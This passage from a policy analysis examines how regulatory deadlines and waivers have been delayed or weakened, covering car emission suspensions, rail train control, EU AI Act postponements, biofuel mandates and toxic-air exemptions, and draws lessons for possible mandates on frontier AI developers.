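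Karp's firms are too small to influence the regulator individually. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, studied the opposite case, an industry that chooses its investment jointly. As Puller (2006) summarises the model in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not fully know what the industry can invent, so the industry has an incentive to underinvest, since poor progress can win it a weaker standard. Joint choice is a reasonable assumption for an industry that colludes, as the Justice Department alleged in 1969 that the carmakers had, but less so for one whose firms are racing each other.

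*Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) assumes that a regulation works only if firms make irreversible investments that lower the cost of complying. Firms can then force the regulator to void the rule by refusing to invest. The paper shows that an emissions tax alone may not solve this problem, but tradable permits can. Karp's model helps explain why. When few firms invest, permits are scarce and expensive, which rewards any firm that does invest. One firm's refusal therefore makes investing more attractive to the others, rather than less. All firms may invest even if nobody ever trades a permit, so a lack of trading can be a sign that the policy worked.

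Permits suit pollutants for which a tonne from one factory does roughly the same harm as a tonne from another. They would suit few of the standards a government might set for frontier developers. For example, one developer's unusually good security does not cancel the danger from a rival that protects its model weights badly.

A regulator can sometimes wait to see what firms can do before setting policy without doing any harm. D'Amato and Dijkstra modelled many small firms under permits or taxes, with a regulator that does not know what cleaner technology will cost to run. If the regulator sets its policy after the firms have invested, it can infer that cost and achieve the best result for society. But no firm in this model is big enough to change the policy by failing to invest. Frontier developers are few, and each could reasonably expect its own lack of preparation to affect what the government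 does.

### Why firms invest at all

Kleit (1988) pointed out in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* that carmakers did eventually install emission controls, although the simplest version of the commitment problem implies that firms certain of relief would invest nothing. He suggested that firms invest because they cannot be sure whether the enforcing agency or the president will prevail. In his model, the agency always prefers to enforce because it answers to the congressional committee that sponsored the standard. The president weighs the cost to the whole country and would like to relax the standard if firms are unready, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency. For firms to invest, therefore, part of the government must be willing to enforce the standard even when relief would serve the public better.

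Kleit's firm can improve its product early and cheaply, or late and expensively. A carmaker that has not developed more efficient engines, for instance, can still meet a fuel economy standard by selling fewer large cars. Both costs rise with the square of the improvement, multiplied by a for early work and by b for late work. If P is the probability that the president will grant relief, the firm's early investment in the final year, as a fraction of the ideal, is:

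(1 − P)(a + b) / (a + (1 − P)b)

If b is twice a, a 50 per cent chance of relief still leaves early investment at 75 per cent of the ideal. Early investment falls to 25 per cent when the chance of relief is 90 per cent, and to zero when relief is certain. Moderate doubt about a deadline may therefore do limited damage when a single firm can adjust its investment by small amounts. The three developers in the invented example faced an all-or-nothing choice and watched each other, so similar doubt could stop them from investing at all.

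In Kleit's model, once the president has overruled the agency and granted relief, the firm knows that this can happen and makes no early investment the following year. A president who cares about later years may therefore refuse relief, unless the firm has invested so little that enforcement would be very expensive. An approaching election makes relief more likely because it encourages the president to give less weight to later years.

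EPA does not fit this account well, since it granted two suspensions itself. But Kleit's general point still holds if one part of the government is harder to persuade than another. That point also supports Gerard and Lave's argument that carmakers took EPA more seriously because the agency could not grant long delays on its own.

### How the judges compared the two possible mistakes

In 1972 EPA had to decide whether to grant a suspension without knowing whether the technology would be ready. George Allen, an enforcement official on its hearing panel, argued that refusal was the safer mistake. If EPA refused and nobody could meet the limits, he reasoned, the companies could apply again and the agency could relax the limits. If it granted a suspension and the technology then arrived, EPA probably could not reverse the decision because many people would already have relied on it.

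The judges concluded the opposite. They thought a wrongful suspension would do little harm, because the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that a one-year delay would have only a small effect on total emissions, even without interim standards. By the Academy's figures, the limits for 1974 cars had already cut hydrocarbons by 80 per cent and carbon monoxide by 69 per cent compared with uncontrolled cars. Refusing a suspension might even increase pollution, because the Academy expected the 1975 controls to make cars harder to drive from cold and less economical, so buyers might keep their older, dirtier cars longer. A wrongful refusal could also disrupt production, put people out of work and harm the company that had done most to comply.

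This reasoning is persuasive for a single year, but it gives less weight to what firms learn from a suspension about the next deadline, which is the main harm from relief in Kleit's model. The judges did discuss this danger, calling a suspension a "symbolic compromise" with the goal of clean air and insisting that their ruling gave no support to any further delay. They also argued that a limited "safety valve" made it fairer, and so easier, to enforce the absolute limit due in 1976. Their argument depended heavily on relief ending after one year, but Congress renewed the suspension clause in 1974.

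### How late relief punishes the leader

The judges saw another flaw in Allen's plan. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. It had concentrated on the noble-metal catalysts that EPA considered most effective, while GM had mainly tested cheaper base metals. EPA based its forecast that GM would comply on a hypothetical car, combining a GM engine's emissions with the performance of converters tested mostly on Fords. If GM failed to comply in 1974, the government would probably relax the limits to a level that GM could meet. By then Ford would have equipped its factories for the stricter limits, and its cars would perform worse than GM's because the available emission controls reduced performance.

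Leventhal's opinion called it ironic that Ford's technological lead might hurt the company. That possibility also weakens Allen's claim that EPA could correct a wrongful refusal of an extension, because relaxing the limits would rescue GM but would not return the money Ford had spent. The obvious remedy is to grant any relief early, before the leader commits itself, but then the laggards also learn sooner that they can slow down.

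Something similar later happened with fuel economy standards, which Congress set in 1975. Carmakers petitioned for relief in 1984 and 1985, and according to Kleit, the government granted it only when the affected model years were starting. Puller notes that GM and Ford generally opposed the 27.5 miles per gallon standard in the 1980s, while Chrysler, which had dropped many of its large cars, favoured a higher one. A company in Chrysler's position gains nothing when the government excuses its rivals at the last minute.

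The prospect of delay also affects outside suppliers. *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries* (Heyes, 1995) models an agency that chooses how long to wait before updating a standard. In the model, longer delays encourage the regulated industry to do more of its own research but discourage outside developers. Extra time is therefore not always wasted, but it may drive away the firms best placed to prove the industry wrong about what is feasible.

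The leader's incentives look better in Puller's own model. The regulator announces a standard, firms invest in meeting it, and the regulator then revises it in light of their progress. A monopolist holds back investment to get a weaker rule. But when several firms compete, one that can comply cheaply may benefit from a stricter rule that raises its rivals' costs by more than its own. Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tighter energy standards. This incentive can be so strong that a regulator that can't commit to a standard in advance gets more innovation than one that can.

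Puller and the judges disagree because they assume the regulator follows different firms. In Puller's model the standard tightens as firms innovate, so a leading firm can raise it. The judges expected the slowest of the big firms to set it. Puller acknowledges that a regulator may hold back if a strict rule would drive weaker firms out of the market, and reports that the Department of Energy had this concern about refrigerators. Ford was in a worse position than Whirlpool because the government could hardly have done without GM's cars.

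The judges briefly considered two ways to protect a leader. A regulator could make the laggard meet the strict standard on some of its vehicles, or Congress could compensate the leader. They thought Congress had provided for neither, but Ruckelshaus's California plan came close to the first because it made the lagging companies fit catalysts too.

Economists have since proposed making the laggard compensate the leader directly. Gersbach (2002), in *How to get firms to invest*, designed a scheme that taxes firms that fail to comply and pays the money to firms that do. If all firms comply, nobody pays or receives anything. Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, tested such a scheme in a model with two firms. When the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and each unit of pollution does the same damage, the regulator can always get both to invest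 by announcing the right subsidy. When they sell identical products and compete on price, the scheme gets only one firm to invest. The government must also commit to the scheme, though not to exact rates. Breitscheidel and Gersbach defend this assumption by arguing that a new regulatory framework takes time to develop.

### A developer that delays a release

A frontier developer that delayed a release to build safeguards could end up in Ford's position. Suppose a mandate caps how often AI agents leave their authorised scope. One developer holds back its new model until it meets the cap, while two rivals keep selling theirs and ask for more time. If the government extends the deadline, the careful developer will have paid for the safeguards and lost customers to rivals that haven't paid for them.

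In the invented example, an extension might also cost each ready developer $1 billion in lost business. A developer that expects both rivals to be unready would then face an expected cost of $2.9 billion if it complies and $1 billion if it does not. The charge needed to make it invest anyway would rise from about $1.1 billion to about $2.1 billion. The developer would gain customers if the deadline held and its rivals had to stop selling. But at a 10 per cent chance of enforcement, that gain would have to exceed $19 billion to make investing when its rivals do not worthwhile. If the ready developer received the $3 billion charges on its two unready rivals, it could expect $5.4 billion, which would more than cover its costs.

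The comparison with Ford is closest for safeguards that users notice. A safeguard that slows an agent down or makes it refuse legitimate requests puts the developer at a disadvantage for as long as its rivals do without one. Better protection of model weights is largely invisible to users and also guards the developer's own investment, so the developer would regret it less if the deadline were extended. Software is also easier to undo than a factory, so after an extension a developer could switch off an unpopular safeguard almost at once. But it could not recover the months of sales it had lost while building the safeguard.

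## Deadlines moved by legislatures: train control and AI laws

An agency usually has to justify an extension with findings that a court can review, but a legislature can pass another law. In 2008 Congress ordered American railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015. The system automatically slows or stops trains to prevent accidents such as collisions and derailments caused by speeding. In 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed railways that met certain conditions until the end of 2020. In July 2026 the European Union postponed part of its AI Act days before that part was due to apply.

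### A law passed in five weeks

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* reports that Congress was already considering a narrower bill and that the crash sped up its progress. The new law was signed on October 16.

Congress specified the accidents that positive train control had to prevent and left the choice of technology to the railways. Engineers had been developing such systems since 1983, and some early ones worked but cost too much to install nationwide. The law forced railways to integrate technology more than to invent any single part of it. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) explains that a railway needed more than 20 major components, many of them first-generation, and had to make them work together. The system also had to communicate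 with the trains of every other railway using the same track, and one large freight company had 260 such tenants.

In 2009 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, estimated that train control equipment would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain. It expected the system to prevent about $90 million in accident losses a year, about a tenth of the maintenance cost alone. FRA later put the full cost at about $14 billion. It also projected $4 billion a year in business benefits, but these depended on a more capable version that the freight railways were not installing. The railways had little commercial reason to hurry, and on FRA's figures a few years' delay would save money overall.

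### The threat to stop the trains

Both houses of Congress considered postponing the deadline in 2012. A Senate bill would have let the Department of Transportation extend it a year at a time until the end of 2018, for railways that had made a good-faith effort. A House committee preferred the end of 2020. Neither proposal became law, but the railways now knew that many legislators were willing to move the date. The extension that Congress passed in 2015 also used 2018 and 2020.

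By August 2013, most railways said they would miss the deadline, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013). In September 2015, GAO published the results of interviews with 29 railways. Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, three could give no date, and only five expected to have the system working on their own tracks in time.

The railways then told the Senate what they would do if the deadline stood. *Freight Railroads May Halt Service Unless Congress Acts* (Lowy, 2015) reported that Union Pacific planned to stop carrying chlorine, ammonia and similar chemicals several weeks before the deadline, and to stop long-distance passenger trains several days before it. The company's president warned that cities might lack chlorine to purify drinking water. The president of BNSF, another of the largest freight railways, expected congestion to "effectively shut down" its network.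 Virginia Railway Express, a commuter line, wrote in a letter that it would prepare to end all service from January 1 unless Congress acted by November 1 (VRE, 2015).

The railways were now offering to shut down to comply with a standard, whereas in the 1970s the government had been unwilling to shut down the car industry to enforce one. FRA's head promised to enforce the law, but the fine she could impose for wilfully failing to equip a section of track was only about $25,000. The railways had more serious worries than the fine. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Railroads, Shippers, Labor, and Retailers Agree* (2015), a page arguing for an extension, they feared for their insurance, expected lawsuits after any accident and risked breaking laws that protect rail workers.

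It was unclear whether the railways could legally stop, because they have a duty to carry freight. Fortune (2015) reported that the chairman of the board that enforces this duty called the question "a case of first impression" and would not predict the answer. Some of the companies may have been bluffing, but Congress could have found out only by risking a shortage of chemicals used to treat drinking water. Congress enacted the extension on October 29, three days before Virginia Railway Express's cut-off.

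A frontier developer could make a similar threat if hospitals or government offices had come to depend on its models. It could announce that it would comply by withdrawing the models on the day the mandate took effect, and leave its customers to complain to the legislature.

### Relief that a railway had to earn

Every railway got a three-year extension. To get up to two more years, a railway had to install all the necessary hardware and acquire its radio spectrum by the end of 2018, and FRA had to approve its new schedule. GAO noted that FRA had to grant this second extension to any railway that met the statutory conditions.

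Under the suspension clause of the Clean Air Act, slow progress could help a carmaker's case as long as the company seemed to be trying. A railway had much less reason to wait for an extension, because it had to show that it had bought and installed the equipment and could be denied the extra time if it had moved slowly.

| Date | Readiness |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | 5 of 29 railways interviewed expected to meet the deadline on their own tracks |
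| June 2018 | System operating on 66 per cent of the required freight route miles, and installed on 93 per cent of freight and 73 per cent of passenger locomotives |
| End of 2018 | 4 of 42 railways completely finished |
| End of 2019 | Still 4 finished, though more than three-quarters were finished or in advanced testing |
| December 29, 2020 | System operating on all 57,536 required route miles |

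The commuter railways came closest to missing the conditions for an extension. About three months before the end of 2018, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) told a hearing that nine of them might not qualify. Almost all the railways eventually received extensions, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020). Software problems then forced some to compress their schedules, and the pandemic added a further risk, but the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced completion two days before the final deadline.

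Federal funding and a smaller scope also made completion easier. The Department of Transportation provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans, equal to roughly a quarter of the estimated cost. FRA had also let railways leave out lines that would no longer carry passengers or the most dangerous chemicals, which was expected to remove about 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles.

### Accidents while the railways were unfinished

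Sumwalt (2018), the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, told a House committee that train control could have prevented 22 accidents that had killed 29 people and injured more than 500 since the 2008 law.

The extension cannot explain all of these. A derailment in the Bronx killed four people in 2013 and another in Philadelphia killed eight in May 2015, both before the first deadline. Two fatal passenger accidents happened during the extension, on lines where installation was under way. A derailment in Washington State in December 2017 killed three people, according to the Associated Press' *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*, and a collision in South Carolina followed two months later. But keeping the 2015 deadline would have prevented these deaths only if the railways had stopped running trains on those lines, or had installed the equipment faster because they believed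 the deadline would hold.

The NTSB had been asking for automatic train control for half a century. It counted 154 preventable accidents from 1969 to 2019, and the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* puts the death toll at 305. In February 2019, board member Jennifer Homendy told CNN (2019) that there should be "no more extensions". Congress did not extend the deadline again.

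### Why the railways were late

The government itself caused some of the delay. In May 2013 the Federal Communications Commission stopped the railways from putting up radio poles for more than a year while it worked out how to protect historic and tribal sites. FRA took about seven months to review the first safety plan it received. These plans could exceed 5,000 pages, and the agency had 13 staff to give technical support.

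But Congress had been debating a later deadline since 2012, so the halt to construction cannot have been the original reason for it. The Senate Commerce Committee wanted the extension and so had reason to blame other agencies, but it attributed "most delays" to new and complex technology. In GAO's interviews, 22 of the 29 railways named integration and testing as an actual or possible cause of delay, and 21 were worried about FRA's resources. Small railways also had trouble finding suppliers. Only two companies made the central servers, and one commuter railway reported that some of its costs had tripled.

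The technical difficulty was therefore real, and some extra time was probably unavoidable after 2013. The railways' 2015 campaign had more influence on the form of the relief. FRA could have kept the old deadline and fined late railways while they kept working, but the threat to stop service made that option look dangerous, so Congress moved the date for everyone.

### Europe's missing standards

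The EU postponed duties that require much less invention. The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems according to their use, whether or not a frontier developer built them. One group, listed in Annex III, includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. The other, under Annex I, covers AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, which already have their own safety laws. Providers must deal with problems such as bias, inaccuracy and vulnerability to attack.

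*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the Annex III duties by 16 months, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the Annex I duties by 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the original Annex III deadline.

Its recitals, which set out the official reasons, cite late preparation by public and standards bodies. Companies can usually show that they comply with European product law by following harmonised standards, which are detailed specifications from European standards organisations. The standards for high-risk AI were late, as were official guidance and the national authorities that would supervise the rules. According to the recitals, the added costs of applying the duties on time would have outweighed the benefit of keeping the original date.

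This is a good argument for some delay. A company that wanted to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what the standards would require, and might have had to rebuild its system once they appeared. The recitals are less convincing in claiming that the wider changes leave the level of protection unchanged. If a faulty system rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant will not have the protection they would have had under the original timetable.

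The Commission had first proposed tying the new dates to the standards, which A&O Shearman (2026) calls a "readiness-linked stop-the-clock". A transition period would have begun once the standards and other specifications were in place. Leaseurope, an industry association, notes that the Annex III duties would have applied by December 2, 2027 even if the standards were not ready.

Parliament and the member states replaced the Commission's plan with fixed dates. For Annex III they chose the latest date that plan allowed, so companies get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. The advantage is that companies know when the duties begin, and nobody can postpone them merely by holding up a standard. The Commission's plan would have given any company with influence over the drafting of standards a reason to go slowly.

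Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the dates no longer depend on the standards. The advice is sensible, but August 2026 was also a fixed date before it was postponed. According to the recitals, the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time. If they are late, companies will be able to use the same argument for an extension in 2027.

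Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" instead of solving that problem. Campaigners who want strict rules object mainly to the treatment of systems that reach the market before the new dates.

### Systems that may never have to comply

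Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change. Postponing the duties also gave companies 16 more months to launch exempt Annex III systems and 12 more months to launch exempt Annex I systems.

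The exemption also covers copies sold later. According to the recitals, once a company has lawfully sold or put into use a single unit, it can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A company that sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 could sell the unchanged system to thousands of private employers in the 2030s without meeting the high-risk duties.

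Soares (2026) quotes critics of the provision in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that such a hiring system might stay outside the law "indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a "loophole" and thought it gave companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early, since those would otherwise face the most obligations.

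The strength of this incentive depends on how often a system changes. A provider that regularly improves its software may soon make a significant change and lose the exemption. It could also hold back improvements to keep the exemption, which would leave employers using an older and possibly less fair system. The definition of a significant change therefore matters a great deal, because a provider that could replace the underlying AI model without triggering the duties might keep the exemption for the life of the product.

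The same question would be more pressing for a mandate on frontier developers. Developers replace their leading models often, so an exemption for existing models might soon become irrelevant. But if a developer could keep retraining an exempt model and selling it under the old approval, the exemption would protect the newest technology as well as the old.

### Rules that kept their dates

The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, which are the part of the AI Act aimed most directly at frontier developers. Legal 500 notes that since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, inspection powers and sole responsibility for many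 of the systems that developers build on their own models.

The duties on general-purpose models probably kept their date partly because fewer institutions had to be ready. The Commission alone supervises these models, and developers can rely on a code of practice that it has assessed as adequate. The high-risk rules needed authorities in every member state and a set of technical standards. The general-purpose duties were also easier to meet, so they are only weak evidence that a strict performance standard would keep its date.

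The law that postponed the old duties also added new prohibitions. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the rule without intending such uses if they are foreseeable and its safeguards are inadequate. The recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the risk. Matching the state of the art requires only existing technology, but the second condition might require more.

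### Four months to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market received a grace period until December 2, officially to let them adapt without disrupting the market. Negotiators had shortened the period from a proposed six months, according to Mondaq.

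This relief was more limited than the exemption for high-risk systems. An older image generator had to comply by a set date even if its provider never changed it, so launching early gained a company at most four months. During those months the relief favoured established companies over new ones, since a system launched in September had to mark its output immediately.

The date also appears to have held. On November 20, Legal 500 still listed December 2 as the end of the grace period. Even so, compliance could be poor, for instance if few of the marks survive ordinary handling.

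### Late governments and persistent companies

| Duty | Original date | New date | Main reason given for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train control | End of 2015 | End of 2018, or 2020 with conditions | New technology, with some delays by agencies |
| EU high-risk uses | August 2026 | December 2027 | Late standards, guidance and authorities |
| EU high-risk products | August 2027 | August 2028 | Late standards, guidance and authorities |
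| EU marking by existing systems | August 2026 | December 2026 | Time for providers to adapt |
| EU power to fine providers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged | None |

Campaigners attribute the European changes to lobbying. Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that business groups accounted for 69 per cent of Commission meetings in 2025 and non-governmental organisations for 16 per cent. At one consultation, the organisers polled participants on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". The meeting figures show that companies had better access to the Commission, but not that this access changed the dates. The standards were late, which would have been a reason for delay even without lobbying.

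Lobbying seems to explain the narrower scope of the high-risk rules better than it explains their later dates, since late standards do not account for the change in scope. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime and into its own safety law, which the Commission must now amend so that equivalent AI requirements apply by August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether some products count as high-risk. Many industry groups had argued against making companies comply with two sets of rules for one product. Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator, accepted that the overlap was a real problem but warned that moving AI rules into sectoral laws could weaken them.

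Official lateness and lobbying can also reinforce each other, because a company asking for more time is much more persuasive when the government has missed its own deadlines. This would be a serious weakness in a mandate on frontier developers, because the government would have to prepare a great deal. For instance, it would need a reliable test and qualified examiners to enforce a cap on how often AI agents leave their authorised scope. If these were not ready, even a developer that had built the safeguards could not prove that it complied, and its less careful rivals would have a respectable reason to ask for an extension.

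## Waivers, exemptions and agency discretion

Governments can also weaken a standard without moving its deadline. They can exempt particular firms, cut the amount required each year, or define a product so that the standard doesn't cover it. The original requirement stays in the statute, so the law may look much stricter than it is.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The effect of a waiver clause depends mostly on who must prove that the technology is unavailable, who decides, how long the waiver lasts, what evidence the decision requires and whether a court can overturn it. American laws differ widely on these points.

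| Form of relief | Who must show that the technology is unavailable | Who decides | How long relief lasts | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the 1975 car emission limits | The carmaker | EPA, after a public hearing | One year | Yes |
| Cellulosic biofuel waiver | Nobody has to apply, because EPA forecasts production | EPA | One year at a time | Yes |
| Presidential exemption from toxic-air rules | The statute names nobody | The president | Two years in the 2025 orders | Disputed |
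| Delay or repeal of the passive-restraint rule for cars | The agency must explain its decision | The road-safety agency | As long as the agency chooses | Yes |

Putting the burden of proof on the firm makes sense because the firm holds most of the evidence, but the burden can shift to the agency. When the carmakers challenged EPA's refusal to suspend the 1975 limits, Judge Leventhal agreed that they had to supply their test data. EPA had results from about 500 test vehicles, including some run by catalyst makers, and only one had met the limits. But EPA had based its refusal on a forecast, so it had to show that the forecast was reliable.

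EPA's forecasting method was weak. The agency multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor" to estimate its emissions at 50,000 miles. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars it used a factor of 0.80, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under EPA's factor, within the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 grams under the Academy's. EPA never explained the difference, and it published the details of its method eleven weeks after its decision, too late for the companies to criticise them at the hearing. A regulator that intends to refuse waivers therefore needs good forecasts, even if the statute puts the burden on the applicant.

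### A biofuel mandate that shrank to fit production

Cellulosic biofuel comes from the fibrous parts of plants, such as switchgrass and farm waste. In 2007 Congress ordered refiners and importers to buy 100 million gallons of it for 2010, rising to 16 billion gallons for 2022. Nobody was producing it on a commercial scale when Congress set these volumes, according to the federal appeals court ruling *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2013). The law therefore included a waiver. EPA had to forecast production each year and, if the forecast fell short of the statutory volume, cut the requirement to match.

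The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026) lists the original and reduced volumes. Some appear below, in millions of gallons adjusted to the energy content of ethanol.

| Year | Volume in the statute | Volume EPA required | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 6.5% |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.5, until the court struck it down | 2.1% |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.1% |
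| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 5.4% |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 4.9% |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 3.9% |

Even the reduced volumes were too high at first. EPA expected some production in both 2010 and 2011, but the industry produced none in either year.

The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, challenged EPA's forecast for 2012, which was about a quarter higher than the one from the government's energy statistics office. EPA had said it was weighing uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry". The judges ruled that the forecast had to aim at accuracy, because Congress had told EPA to predict what would happen. An inflated forecast would require refiners to buy fuel that did not exist or pay fines.

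The judges also thought EPA was putting pressure on the wrong companies. Refiners had to buy the fuel, but other firms had the expertise to make it and stood to profit from it. The opinion parodied the policy: "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The court said that in an ordinary technology-forcing case, where the regulated industry can do the inventing, an agency may rely on future technology if it identifies the main remaining steps and gives plausible reasons to expect the industry to complete them in time. The ruling therefore does not prevent an ambitious standard for the companies that control the technology.

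The judges' reading of the waiver was convincing, but it left a mandate that forced very little. Producers had a real incentive to expand because they could count on refiners to buy their fuel. If they made no progress, however, EPA had to lower the requirement and nobody was penalized. The court also let EPA keep the larger requirement for advanced biofuels unchanged in 2012, because imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could fill the gap. Refiners could therefore meet much of the law with existing fuels while the part that required new technology shrank.

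EPA weakened the programme further by missing its own deadlines, since a requirement set after the year has ended can't change what anyone produced during it. It set the 2014 volumes in November 2015 and the 2021 volumes in July 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2022) reports that EPA also lowered the 2020 requirements based on the fuel Americans had actually used.

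Since 2023, EPA has chosen the volumes itself, and it must by law set cellulosic volumes that it does not expect to waive. It nevertheless waived part of the requirement for both 2024 and 2025. The required volume has still grown, to 1.36 billion gallons for 2026. But most of the fuel counted as cellulosic is natural gas made from biogas, according to EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), so the growth is weak evidence of whether the law succeeded in getting producers to make liquid fuel from grasses and farm waste.

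Small refineries can be exempted separately if they show "disproportionate economic hardship". In 2023 EPA thought it was unlikely to exempt any of them for 2023, 2024 or 2025, but it granted exemptions in August and November 2025. It then added 70 per cent of the exempted volumes to the industry's requirements for 2026 and 2027. This partly protects the total and gives other refiners a reason to oppose exemptions, because they will have to make up the difference. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would forbid such transfers from 2028 but would also make petitions for exemptions public.

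### Presidential exemptions from toxic-air rules

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from a toxic-air standard if he determines that the necessary technology is "not available" and that the exemption serves national security. No president had used this power before 2025. The exemption works as a waiver because it excuses named plants for a limited time.

In March 2025 the EPA announced that companies could request exemptions from air quality rules by email. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) drew on 3,000 pages of those emails and reported that President Donald Trump had given more than 180 facilities two extra years to comply. The facilities were in 38 states and Puerto Rico, and about 250,000 people lived within a mile of them.

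Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* describes who received the exemptions. Its writer is a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) who is suing over them. The figures for chemical plants, sterilisers and coke plants also come from NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump*, Law360's *Groups File CAA Suit In D.C. Over Ethylene Oxide Exemption Proclamation* (2026) and a complaint published by Earthjustice.

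| Industry | Plants excused |
|---|---|
| Coal-fired power | 71, about a third of the industry |
| Chemical manufacturing | 50, nearly a quarter of those regulated, and later 70 |
| Commercial sterilisation | 40, nearly 45 per cent |
| Coke for steelmaking | All 11 |
| Taconite iron-ore processing | The whole industry |
| Copper smelting | One of the two operating smelters |

The president offered little evidence for these decisions. The proclamations are each only slightly longer than a page and declare in almost identical words that the technology "does not exist in a commercially viable form". This wording loosens the test, because equipment can exist and work but cost more than a company wants to pay. The security reasons are also broad. For taconite, the president cited the need to sustain domestic steel capacity, according to Law360's *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory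 Picture* (2025).

EPA's findings are the strongest evidence against the proclamations. In October 2025 the agency concluded that coke plants would not "face significant immediate compliance challenges" under their new standards. Six weeks later the president determined that the technology to meet those standards was not available. The plaintiffs also say that some coal plants and sterilisers had already reported emissions low enough to comply, and that some of the suspended rules require regular checks for leaks rather than new equipment.

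Environmental groups have filed five lawsuits, all still pending in August 2026. The government argues that courts cannot review the president's determinations. *Trump Says Court Can't Review Rule Delay For Chemical Cos* (Kim, 2026) reports that in the chemical-plant case the government also argued that the groups lacked standing, the legal right to sue, because they had not shown an injury from every exempted facility. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*, a judge paused the coal-plant case from September 2025 until March 2026 because EPA was reconsidering the underlying rules. If EPA repeals them before the court decides the case, the plants may never have to comply and the court may never rule on whether the waivers were lawful. The coke-plant complaint alleges that this was the real purpose of the exemption, and that Congress had forbidden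 that kind of delay.

A September 2026 ruling is somewhat encouraging for the plaintiffs. The D.C. Circuit held that the Energy Department had exceeded its authority by forcing a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its retirement date (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). The department had relied on an emergency power that the court called "a narrow, last-resort backstop" (Grist, *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*). But that case concerned an agency's order under a different statute, while the toxic-air cases depend on whether a president's own finding should be more protected from court review than an agency's.

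### Light trucks and the power of definitions

The 1973 ruling on car emissions also created an exemption that carmakers did not have to renew. The strict 1975 limits applied to "light duty vehicles", which EPA had defined to include goods vehicles of up to 6,000 pounds. International Harvester made light trucks that hauled heavy loads and towed trailers, which requires more engine power and produces hotter exhaust. EPA did not dispute that the company's vehicles would fail the limits, but it refused relief on the ground that other manufacturers could meet the demand for new cars.

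The judges decided that Congress had used "light duty vehicles" to mean passenger cars. They relied on a Senate report that distinguished cars, which had to meet a rigid timetable, from "trucks and buses and other commercial vehicles". Light trucks therefore came under separate standards, which EPA could set without requiring the 90 per cent cut.

International Harvester had asked for a suspension for its own vehicles only. The judges refused, partly because Ford's light trucks had failed too and partly because an excused company could sell cheaper vehicles that performed better than its rivals'. Exempting the whole class was fairer to competitors, but it excused more vehicles and had no end date. To get a suspension, a carmaker had to prove that it had tried to comply, while a truck maker only had to show that its vehicle counted as a truck. The two classes were hard to separate because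 multipurpose vehicles did many of the same jobs as passenger cars. The judges let EPA decide how to classify these vehicles, and it later placed most of them under the truck rules.

### Passive restraints: an agency that could change its own rule

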